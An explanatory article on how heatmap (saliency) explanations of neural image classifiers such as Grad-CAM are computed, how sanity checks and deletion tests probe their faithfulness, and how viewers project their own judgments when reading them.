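# How people misread heatmap explanations of neural networks

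## What a heatmap over an image shows and what it leaves out

A heatmap explanation is a coloured layer over an image that marks the regions said to have influenced a neural network's output. Red usually marks strong influence and blue weak influence. Researchers also call it a saliency map, and they call the algorithm that computes the colours an attribution method. The best-known method is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Müller (2024) wrote in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* that the paper introducing it had been cited more than 20,000 times.

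*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) opens with a photograph of a dog and a cat. The heatmap for the category "tiger cat" is red over the cat and leaves the dog clear. As Selvaraju and colleagues point out, this heatmap easily locates the cat but leaves unclear why the network's answer is "tiger cat" in particular. It therefore gives no support to a reader who assumes that the network recognised the cat by its striped coat, as a person would.

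### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a number, the class score, for each category on a fixed list. ImageNet, a photo collection that researchers use to train and test many classifiers, has 1,000 categories, including "tiger cat", "boxer" and "airliner". A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the most probable category is the network's output.

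A long series of layers connects the pixels to the scores. In a convolutional network, the type Grad-CAM was originally built for, each of the main layers produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers that measure how strongly one visual pattern is present at each place in the image. The patterns emerge in training without anyone choosing them. In the late layers, some correspond roughly to things with names, such as an ear or a wheel, but many do not.

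The grids in late layers are coarse. In VGG-16, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes a recogniser with a grid of the same size, in which each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, so the heatmap can show which region of the hand matters but cannot separate one finger from the next. Grad-CAM still uses late layers because, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, their feature maps carry more information about the class than single pixels do. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the heatmaps got steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers.

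### How Grad-CAM makes the picture

The user supplies a trained network and an image, and picks a class. The rest is arithmetic:

1. For every cell of every feature map in the chosen layer, compute the gradient of the class score. The gradient is the rate at which the score would rise or fall if the number in that cell went up slightly.
2. Average the gradients over all the cells of a feature map. The average is the weight of that feature map. A positive weight means that more of the pattern raises the class score, and a negative weight means that more of it lowers the score.
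3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together, cell by cell.
4. Set every negative number in the sum to zero.
5. Enlarge the coarse grid to the size of the image, filling in smoothly between the cells.
6. Rescale the numbers so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
7. Turn the numbers into colours and blend them with the photograph.

Steps 1 to 4 are the method proper, and Selvaraju and colleagues write them in two equations:

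$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \qquad\qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score of class $c$ before softmax, $A_{ij}^k$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid, $\alpha_k^c$ is the weight of feature map $k$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Step 6 rescales the heatmap by subtracting its minimum from every value and dividing by the difference between its maximum and minimum.

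Steps 5 to 7 shape much of what a viewer sees, though programmers treat them as mere presentation. Keras' *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, a code example from a popular neural network library, stretches the values to the range 0 to 255, applies a rainbow palette called "jet", resizes the result and lays it over the photo. A 14 × 14 grid holds only 196 numbers, so the soft outline that seems to follow the cat's back comes from enlarging the grid.

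In step 4, Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because they wanted only the features that support the class, and because heatmaps that kept the negative values sometimes spread onto other objects and were worse at locating the right one. Locating the object makes more sense as a goal for a tool that finds objects than for one meant to explain a network, since the network may have relied on something other than the object.

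### What the arithmetic throws away

A toy example shows the losses. Suppose a layer has two feature maps, each a 2×2 grid. Feature map A is [4, 0; 0, 0], where the semicolon separates the rows, so its pattern is present in the upper left of the image. Feature map B is [0, 2; 0, 0], so its pattern is in the upper right. The table shows each step for three sets of weights.

| Weights of A and B | Weighted sum | After removing negatives | After rescaling |
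|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | [2, −1; 0, 0] | [2, 0; 0, 0] | [1, 0; 0, 0] |
| 0.05 and −0.05 | [0.2, −0.1; 0, 0] | [0.2, 0; 0, 0] | [1, 0; 0, 0] |
| 0.5 and −5 | [2, −10; 0, 0] | [2, 0; 0, 0] | [1, 0; 0, 0] |

All three rows produce the same heatmap, with a red upper-left corner on a blue background. In the second row, the evidence is ten times weaker than in the first, but rescaling hides this because it colors the highest cell red no matter how small its value is. In the third row, the upper right counts against the class five times as heavily as the upper left counts for it. The viewer can't see this either, because blue can mean either "irrelevant" or "strong evidence against".

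The loss of strength shows up in real networks. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the dog-and-cat photograph with adversarial noise, a faint disturbance designed to fool a network. VGG-16 then gave "airliner" a probability of 0.9999, while "boxer" fell from 0.4 to about 10⁻²⁰. The heatmap for "boxer" still highlighted the dog accurately. They took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to such noise, and in one sense it is, because the dog-like patterns were still present in the late layers and the heatmap highlighted them. Softmax only compares scores, so the tiny probability for "boxer" means that its score was about 46 points below the "airliner" score. The "boxer" score itself may have been unremarkable. Still, a person who saw only that heatmap could not tell that the network's answer was "airliner".

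Evidence against a class is easier to recover. Selvaraju and colleagues reversed the sign of the gradients and ran the same steps to produce a second heatmap, which shows the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. A viewer given only the ordinary heatmap doesn't see this evidence. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) found that some implementations called Grad-CAM discard negative information even earlier, by leaving negative gradients out of the average in step 2.

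Small objects also fade in the heatmap. The weight of a feature map is an average over the whole grid, so a pattern that occupies few cells tends to get a low weight. In an example from *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which proposed a correction, three feature maps on a grid of 80 cells receive weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. If a photograph shows a large dog and a small one, the small dog may be missing from the heatmap even though it helped raise the score.

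For newer kinds of network, the label "Grad-CAM" can refer to many different heatmaps of the same image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, so it has no convolutional feature maps, and a programmer has to choose a substitute. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted well over 100 plausible heatmaps for a single image in one standard transformer. For a photograph of a terrier, some heatmaps highlighted the dog, others highlighted the surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Wall and colleagues also read 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only versions of the method designed for convolutional networks, and 26 justified an adaptation or explicitly cited one. They worry that researchers may unintentionally publish whichever version looks most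 convincing. The audit does not show how often this happens, and it draws on only three publishers' collections, but readers of those papers usually could not tell whether it had happened.

### Where, but not what

Step 3 loses the most information, and no choice of colours can restore it. The sum merges all the feature maps, often hundreds of them, into a single number per cell. The heatmap still shows that something in a cell raised the score, but not which pattern did, so the viewer has to supply that. A red patch on a bird's head is equally consistent with a network that responds to beaks and one that responds to bright areas, as the overview *xAI-CV* (2025) points out. Müller likewise says that heatmaps can show people where the network uses information, but not what it does with it.

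Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in photographs, and the heatmaps marked faces and hair. They concluded that the network had learned a gender stereotype. The conclusion was right, but the heatmaps alone could not establish it, because a red patch on a face would also fit a network that responds to glasses or surgical caps. The heatmaps helped the researchers decide where to search, but they needed other evidence to identify the problem. The network was mistaking female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, and a count of the training photographs showed that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

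*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog beside two heatmaps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". The two heatmaps look essentially the same. Rudin adds that researchers usually print only the heatmap for the correct class, which hides the problem. Readers who see only that heatmap may think the red patch on the dog explains "husky" very well, because they can't see that it explains "flute" equally well.

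Her heatmaps did not come from Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had presented as the method that does tell classes apart. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this claim in *CASE*. They sampled 1,000 photographs for each of four convolutional networks and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each photograph, they made one heatmap for the network's top answer and one for its runner-up, then measured the overlap between the most strongly marked 5% of pixels in each. For three of the four networks, they could not show that the typical overlap with Grad-CAM on ImageNet was below one half. The fourth network passed this test, but it failed when they took the feature maps from a slightly later layer.

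Some overlap is expected, because a network's top two answers are often two breeds of the same animal. The result does not really contradict the dog-and-cat photograph, where the evidence for the two classes lies in different places. Heatmaps can show only differences in location, so they match when the evidence for two classes is different but lies in the same place.

### Which question the map answers

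Someone who looks at a heatmap for "husky" may want to know different things about the network's answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies these questions along two axes, reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is pointwise if the explanation deals with one class alone ("Why husky?") and contrastive if it compares that class with an alternative ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). Granularity is the breadth of the category, from a single class such as "husky" to a group such as "dog". Each combination can call for a different heatmap. For example, the texture of the fur may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat.

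Ordinary Grad-CAM is pointwise, meaning it explains one class score at a time. To make it contrastive, Elisha and colleagues replace that score with the difference between two class scores and compute the weights from the gradients of that difference. They also leave out step 4, which removes negative values, because those values now carry information about the other class.

Suppose the feature maps A and B from the table have weights of 0.5 and −0.5 for "husky", and 0.5 and −1 for "shih-tzu". Pattern A then supports both breeds equally, and pattern B counts against both, though less against the husky. The two pointwise heatmaps are identical, with a red upper-left corner. The contrastive heatmap uses the husky weights minus the shih-tzu weights, which gives 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and the result is [0, 1; 0, 0]. Everything that favours "husky" over "shih-tzu" is in the upper right, where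 both pointwise heatmaps are blue.

A heatmap does not show which question it answers. Elisha and colleagues argue that viewers may therefore mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. That is plausible, but their experiments involved no viewers and measured only how class scores change when a program blacks out the marked pixels.

### Plausible, faithful, useful

People who call a heatmap "good" can mean several things, and much of the confusion about heatmaps comes from mixing up these meanings. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about networks that process language, gave the definitions that researchers still use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), for instance, adopts them unchanged. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for a heatmap means how closely it matches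 what a person would have marked. Müller, for example, shows a Grad-CAM heatmap of a lighthouse next to the areas that matter most to people, which she estimates by tracking their eyes.

A heatmap's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the network used to produce its output. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the network loses something. They also insist that human judgement should play no part in measuring it. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the network and would not need the explanation. Researchers instead test faithfulness by altering the image or the network and checking what changes.

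An explanation can be convincing or accurate about how a program works without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a convincing but inaccurate explanation is perhaps the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of this kind. An explanation that looked odd would at least have made the judge cautious.

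A heatmap can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever its answer is correct, and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system reaches its answers, but users would soon make better decisions with them because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers.

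*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined explanation-guided learning, which uses explanations during training to steer a network towards the right evidence. The training images contained a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right answer but is not the thing to be identified. Networks that behaved better did not necessarily have more plausible heatmaps, and a more plausible heatmap did not necessarily mean that the network relied less on the shortcut. Müller, who reviewed 68 user studies, warns that usefulness cannot be inferred from automatic scores, whether they measure faithfulness to the network or similarity to the areas that people select.

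## Why a convincing heatmap may not describe the network

If a heatmap describes what a network has learned, then erasing what the network learned should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and some popular attribution methods did badly. Their heatmaps still outlined the bird in a photograph after the network could no longer recognise it. A viewer who judged the heatmaps by how well they fitted the bird would still have approved of them.

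### Heatmaps from networks that have learned nothing

A network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. (These are different from the weights that Grad-CAM assigns to feature maps.) In the weight randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the last layer's weights in a network trained on ImageNet with random numbers and recomputed the heatmap. They then randomised the earlier layers one at a time, back to the first, until nothing the network had learned remained.

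For the label randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled "7", and trained a new network on them. By memorising the shuffled labels, the network matched more than 95% of them on the training images, but it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared this network's heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

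The table gives the results of the weight test.

| Attribution method | How it computes the heatmap | With random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The rate at which the class score changes with each pixel | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | A weighted sum of late feature maps | Changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each layer on the way back to the pixels | Barely changes |
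| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation, for finer detail | Barely changes |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value | Keeps the outline of the object, but scrambles positive and negative evidence |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients collected while the image fades in from black, multiplied by the pixel's value | Same as gradient × input |

The label test gave a similar result. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence when the network had been trained on random labels.

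Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass and that the two "guided" methods fail. But on one of their measures, which compares the local structure of two images, Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the methods that failed.

The last two rows of the table matter most for a human viewer. With the signs kept, the correlation between the old and new heatmaps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so a computer could easily tell them apart. The correlation stayed high when the signs were removed, and a person could still make out the bird. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst might well accept such a heatmap from a network trained on shuffled labels.

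### Why outlines look right

Multiplying the gradient by the input explains part of this. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero everywhere except on the digit. The heatmap therefore takes the shape of the digit whatever the gradient is.

Edges can also appear in a heatmap when the gradient isn't multiplied by the input. For example, a network might have a single layer that slides a small filter along a row of pixels, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The filter adds a pixel's two neighbours and subtracts three times the pixel itself. If the row goes from dark to bright, with values 2, 2, 2, 10, 10, 10 and the end values repeated beyond each end, the filter gives −2, −2, 6, −18, −10, −10. Only the 6 is positive, so only the three pixels that produced it can affect the output. The gradient is 0, 1, −3, 1,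 0, 0, which is nonzero only around the boundary between dark and bright.

The filter in this example is arbitrary and untrained. Other filters would produce different values, but every pixel inside a uniform stretch would still get the same value, so only edges can stand out. Adebayo and colleagues proved this for a one-layer network and suggested that something similar may hold for deeper ones.

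Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a classical program that finds sharp transitions in an image without using a neural network. Its output looked strikingly like that of Guided Backpropagation. They warn of confirmation bias, because an outline of a bird seems a reasonable explanation for the answer "bird". An observer who expects the bird to matter may see its outline and assume the network relied on it.

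The same tendency may explain the near-identical heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" described earlier. Rudin says such matches will be common because heatmaps tend to highlight edges, and a photograph has the same edges whichever class the user asks about. She adds that the heatmaps for all classes could be identical even if the network were always wrong.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

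*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that Guided Backpropagation failed the sanity check partly because of the images used. Each picture in the digit collection contains only a digit, so even an untrained network may respond to the digit, and a correct heatmap of the trained network would mark it too. The heatmaps of the trained and untrained networks would then match even if the attribution method were perfectly faithful.

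Yona and Greenfeld made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so the method does respond to training when the task makes the difference visible. They judged this by eye from sample heatmaps, which people can misread, but they knew which object determined the label.

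Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more serious conflict between the weight test and a test that blurs the regions a heatmap marks and measures how far the network's confidence drops. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient on the weight test but clearly better on the blurring test.

Binder and colleagues trace the conflict to two flaws in the weight test. First, it favours noisy methods. Two random patterns have nothing in common, so a method that produced pure static would get a top score. Second, it requires more change than a faithful heatmap should show. The network is randomised from the last layer down, so the lower layers keep working for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, and a faithful heatmap has to leave the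 lake blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues therefore accept the test as a pass-or-fail check but reject it as a way to rank methods.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the sanity check by averaging each heatmap over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to remove noise. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a similarity scale for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another. So noise distorts the comparison, but most of the gap remained after averaging.

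None of these critics disputes that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. Their objections weaken the case against Guided Backpropagation in particular, but a viewer still can't tell from the picture whether training had any part in it. Passing a test of sensitivity to the weights doesn't show that an explanation is correct, either. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, calls such sensitivity necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

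### Deleting what the heatmap marks

Comparing a heatmap with a box that a person has drawn around the object tests only the heatmap's plausibility. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A heatmap that correctly marked the road would score lower in this comparison.

The deletion and insertion tests evaluate a heatmap without human judgment. In the deletion test, a program removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the network's probability for the class after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability should drop sharply early on. In the insertion test, the program starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise early. Each test's score is the area under the probability curve, which is roughly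 the average probability over the run. Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores are better for insertion.

Suppose a network classifies a photo of a husky in the snow and relies mostly on the snow. When the whole image is covered, the network gives "husky" a probability of 0.1. Uncovering the snow adds 0.6, uncovering the dog's head adds 0.2, and uncovering the body or the sky adds nothing. One heatmap ranks the regions head, body, snow, sky, as a person might. Another ranks them snow, head, body, sky.

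| Heatmap and test | Probability at the start and after each step | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Head first, deletion | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Snow first, deletion | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Head first, insertion | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Snow first, insertion | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.75 |

The heatmap that starts with the snow wins both tests, though most people would prefer the one that starts with the dog.

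### What to put in the hole

A program that removes a pixel has to put something in its place, and the filler also affects the network's output. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the program reveals an oval patch on a plain grey canvas, the network may classify it as a balloon. To reduce this problem, they used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they kept a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

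Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods using 11 fillers for the removed pixels, including black, noise, the local average and shuffled pixels. The ranking under deletion changed with the filler, so a researcher could pick a filler that favours a preferred method. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but about 80% of its score came from images so unlike the training photographs that the network's reaction to them may mean little.

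A pixel's measured importance can depend on how the pixel is altered, even in a network that only multiplies each pixel by a fixed number and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by the pixel's brightness times its multiplier. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the score by an amount that depends on its multiplier but not its brightness. A bright pixel with a small multiplier can therefore count as important when it is set to zero and unimportant when noise is added. Picard and colleagues proved that the attribution method that performs best also differs between these two tests.

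Realistic filler doesn't solve the problem. In the husky example, an image generator asked to fill in the missing snow would probably add more snow, so the probability would barely change and the faithful heatmap would fail the test. Picard and colleagues instead compute a special filler image for each network, designed to give its last layers no information to use. It did better than the standard fillers, but it is still a compromise between removing information and keeping the image natural. The shape of the removed area can also reveal what was there, as *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. Its evaluation includes a test called ROAD that is meant to limit this leak.

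A medical example shows how much deletion scores can depend on the filler. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and ran deletion tests on 116 scans. The table gives some of their deletion scores, where lower is better. "Random" removes patches in random order. In the last column, the transformer skips the removed patches, so nothing replaces them.

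| Method | Black filler | White filler | Darkest value in the scan | Patch skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When patches are replaced with black, choosing them in random order works about as well as following any heatmap, and slightly better than following HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think that such artificial patches disrupt the network wherever they fall. When the transformer skips the patches instead, the heatmaps beat random order by a wide margin.

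The methods' scores did not match how their heatmaps looked. In the malignant case that Poolpol and colleagues show, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, but the methods' scores differed considerably. On a scan without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced visibly different heatmaps, though their scores were nearly the same. The scores are averages over many scans, so they can't prove that any one of the lesion heatmaps was unfaithful. The network was also right only 57% of the time. Poolpol and colleagues correctly argue that a heatmap should describe a weak network as accurately as a strong one, but the methods may rank differently on a better network.

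### The same question for vision-language models

Many people now use vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. A common way to get a heatmap from one is to display its attention, the numbers that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of the others. *AnswerMap* (2026) tests these heatmaps against its own method.

That method cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip separately, and asks whether the strip contains the thing the user asked about. Each cell in an 8 × 8 grid then gets the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column. This takes 16 queries and needs no access to the model's internals, so it also ran on OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Sol.

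*AnswerMap* tests heatmaps for agreement and by deletion. In the agreement test, the model points at an object, and the score is the chance that the heatmap ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell. Guessing would score 0.5. On 800 photographs with descriptions of an object, the new method scored 0.82, or 0.85 with a mix of coarser grids, while attention scored 0.38 even at its best layer. In a control test with a blank image, the new method's score fell to exactly 0.5.

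The agreement test is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may seem. The model that *AnswerMap* mainly used points to the right place in about 94% of these photographs, so a heatmap drawn by a person who had never seen the model would do very well. The test mostly measures whether the heatmap finds the object, which a plausible heatmap does by definition.

Deletion tests come closer to showing what caused an answer. The researchers greyed out the eight cells that the new method ranked highest, an eighth of the image, and repeated questions that the model had answered correctly. On questions about text in photographs, the answer changed in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for the cells that attention ranked highest and 8% for random cells. Blurring the cells instead gave almost the same figures, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the grey filler. The new method had a much smaller advantage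 over occlusion, an older method that covers one cell at a time and records the change in the output. Occlusion reached 49%, and on three other models it came within one percentage point of the new method, using about four times as many queries.

Another experiment in *AnswerMap* shows that a model's answer can depend on a region that does not contain the object it names. When the model said that an absent object was in the picture, deleting the region the heatmap marked reversed 70% of these false answers, compared with 11% for a random region. Such a heatmap may be faithful to the model, but a viewer would be wrong to take the red patch as proof that the object is there.

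The method can also colour places that had no influence. If the object appears at the upper left and again at the lower right, both rows and both columns get high values. The upper right and lower left then get high values too, because the rows and columns cross there, even though those corners are empty.

### What the look of one heatmap can tell a viewer

When a heatmap matches a viewer's intuition, the match is weak evidence about the network if the method would probably have produced it anyway. As an invented example, suppose a viewer thinks a network is equally likely to rely on the dog in a photo or on the snow. An attribution method colours the dog red for 90% of networks that rely on the dog, but also for 85% of those that rely on the snow, because it follows outlines. Seeing the dog in red then raises the probability that the network relies on the dog from 50% to 51%. If the method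 coloured the dog red for only 10% of the snow networks, the probability would rise to 90%. The heatmap could look the same in both cases, so the viewer has to know how the method behaves on other networks and images.

A blank area in a heatmap does not necessarily mean that the network ignored that part of the image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares two kinds of heatmap on photographs with several objects of the same class. One kind marks every pixel that influences the output, and it highlights all the objects. The other marks the smallest set of pixels that is enough to keep the network's answer the same, and it often highlights only a few of the objects. Both can be faithful to the network, even when the second leaves out objects that influenced the output.

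A heatmap that looks odd may still be accurate. If it marks the road under a car in red, the attribution method may have failed, or the network may really use the road. To find out which, researchers can cover the road and run the network again.

A single heatmap can suggest which part of an image to change when testing an explanation. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of sheep in which a network also detected a cow. Their heatmap for "cow" marked the one black sheep, and they suggest that the network had seen few black sheep in training. Their method builds the heatmap by hiding random parts of the image and recording the output, so the black sheep probably did prompt the answer. It is only a guess that its colour was the reason, which they could have checked by making the sheep white in the photograph.

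## How viewers compare a heatmap with the explanation they would give

The heatmap that marked a black sheep as the reason for "cow" is persuasive partly because people can imagine making the same mistake. Viewers can't observe what the network did with the sheep, but they can compare the heatmap with the part of the picture they would have pointed to themselves. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned this idea into equations that predict what viewers will conclude from a given heatmap, and tested the predictions on people.

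### Belief projection

People project their beliefs onto an AI when they assume, without other information, that it will judge an image as they would. For example, someone who sees a barn in a photograph will guess that a network will label it "barn". Yang, Folke and Shafto took the idea of belief projection from research on how people understand one another. When people know nothing about a stranger's tastes or opinions, they tend to start from their own. Older experiments had found that people treat computers as social beings and even attribute personalities to them, so people might well project their beliefs onto an image classifier. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) uses a broader term, cognitive anthropomorphism, for the expectation that AI has the same nature as human intelligence.

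Projection gives good predictions when the network and the viewer agree, but fails when the network makes a mistake that the viewer would not make. A heatmap can help in such cases by showing that the network relied on something unexpected, but only if the viewer interprets the heatmap that way.

### Bayes' rule with the viewer's own marking

The theory describes a viewer who sees a photograph and a heatmap and has to guess which class the network chose. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

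$$P(c \mid h, x) = \frac{p(h \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(h \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $h$ is the heatmap and $c$ is a class such as "barn". The prior, $P(c \mid x)$, is the viewer's belief, before seeing the heatmap, that the network will answer $c$. The likelihood, $p(h \mid c, x)$, is how probable it is that the viewer would have given this heatmap as their own explanation for calling the photograph a $c$. The posterior, $P(c \mid h, x)$, is the viewer's belief that the network will answer $c$ after seeing the heatmap. The sum over every available class $c'$ makes these beliefs add up to 1.

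Viewers project their own judgment onto the network in both the prior and the likelihood. The prior depends on what the viewer sees in the photograph, and the likelihood depends on what the viewer would mark. Someone who knew the network well would instead base the likelihood on how probable it is that this network would produce this heatmap if its answer were $c$. The theory assumes that people lack that knowledge and use themselves as a stand-in for the network.

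The likelihood depends on how similar the heatmap is to the viewer's own marking:

$$p(h \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - s_c)\big] \qquad\qquad s_c = \frac{\sum_i h_i\, m_i^c}{\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i^c)^2}}$$

In these equations, $s_c$ is the similarity for class $c$, $i$ runs over the pixels, $h_i$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $i$, and $m_i^c$ is the value at that pixel in the marking the viewer would make for class $c$. This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they have no marked pixel in common. The positive number $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how strongly similarity affects belief and is the only number in the theory that researchers have to fit to people's answers.

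The exponential form comes from a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987. People extend what they learn about one thing to other things less as those things become more different, and the decline is roughly exponential. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) confirmed the law for natural images, where earlier tests had used small, simple sets of stimuli. This makes the exponential a reasonable choice, though reading a heatmap is a different task from generalising from one object to another.

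### An invented example

Suppose a photograph shows a barn with a weathervane on its roof, and the viewer has to guess whether the network answered "barn" or "flagpole". To keep the arithmetic simple, we divide the picture into four regions and treat each as one pixel.

| Region | Heatmap | Viewer's marking for "barn" | Viewer's marking for "flagpole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weathervane | 1 | 0 | 1 |
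| Sky | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Roof | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Walls | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For "barn", the products of heatmap and marking add up to 0.6. Both square roots are √2, so the similarity is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. For "flagpole", the products add up to 1 and the square roots are √2 and 1, so the similarity is 1 / √2, or about 0.7.

Suppose the viewer's prior is 0.8 for barn and 0.2 for flagpole, and $\lambda$ is 5. The likelihood ratio is exp[5 × (0.7 − 0.3)] = e², or about 7.4 in favour of flagpole. The odds of flagpole against barn therefore rise from 1:4 to 7.4:4, and the viewer's belief in flagpole rises from 0.2 to about 0.65. The heatmap has helped the viewer if the network did answer "flagpole".

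How far the belief moves depends on $\lambda$. The same heatmap would raise belief in flagpole to only 0.27 with $\lambda$ at 1, but to 0.93 with $\lambda$ at 10.

Now suppose the heatmap covers the roof and walls instead, so that its similarity is 0.8 for barn and 0.3 for flagpole. The viewer's belief that the network answered "barn" rises to about 0.98, even if the network answered "flagpole", because the equations include neither the network's real answer nor the faithfulness of the heatmap. Attribution methods that follow outlines, like some of those in the randomisation tests, could produce such a heatmap whichever parts of the image the network had used.

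| Similarity for barn | Similarity for flagpole | Belief in flagpole after the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

The belief stays at 0.2 in the last two rows because only the difference between the similarities matters. When a viewer would mark the same region for both labels, as with two breeds of dog, the heatmap resembles both markings equally and the viewer learns nothing about which breed the network chose. A heatmap that resembles neither marking has the same effect. A real viewer who saw red in an empty corner might well suspect that something had gone wrong, but the theory doesn't account for that suspicion.

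### The test on 89 photographs

Yang, Folke and Shafto tested the theory with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and 89 photographs from 30 ImageNet classes. The network had classified 30 of the photographs correctly and 59 wrongly. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels "the robot" had given. One label was always the true one. The other was the network's wrong answer or, if the network had been right, the class it most often confused with the true one.

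After excluding people who had rushed, the researchers had 41 participants who saw only the photographs and 46 who also saw heatmaps. They made the heatmaps nearly as Petsiuk and colleagues did, by averaging 1,000 random masks and giving more weight to those that kept the network's confidence in the class high.

For each photograph, the prior for a label was the share of the 41 people without heatmaps who chose it. Two more groups drew the markings on the photographs, 65 people for the true labels and 72 for the wrong ones, and the researchers averaged the drawings.

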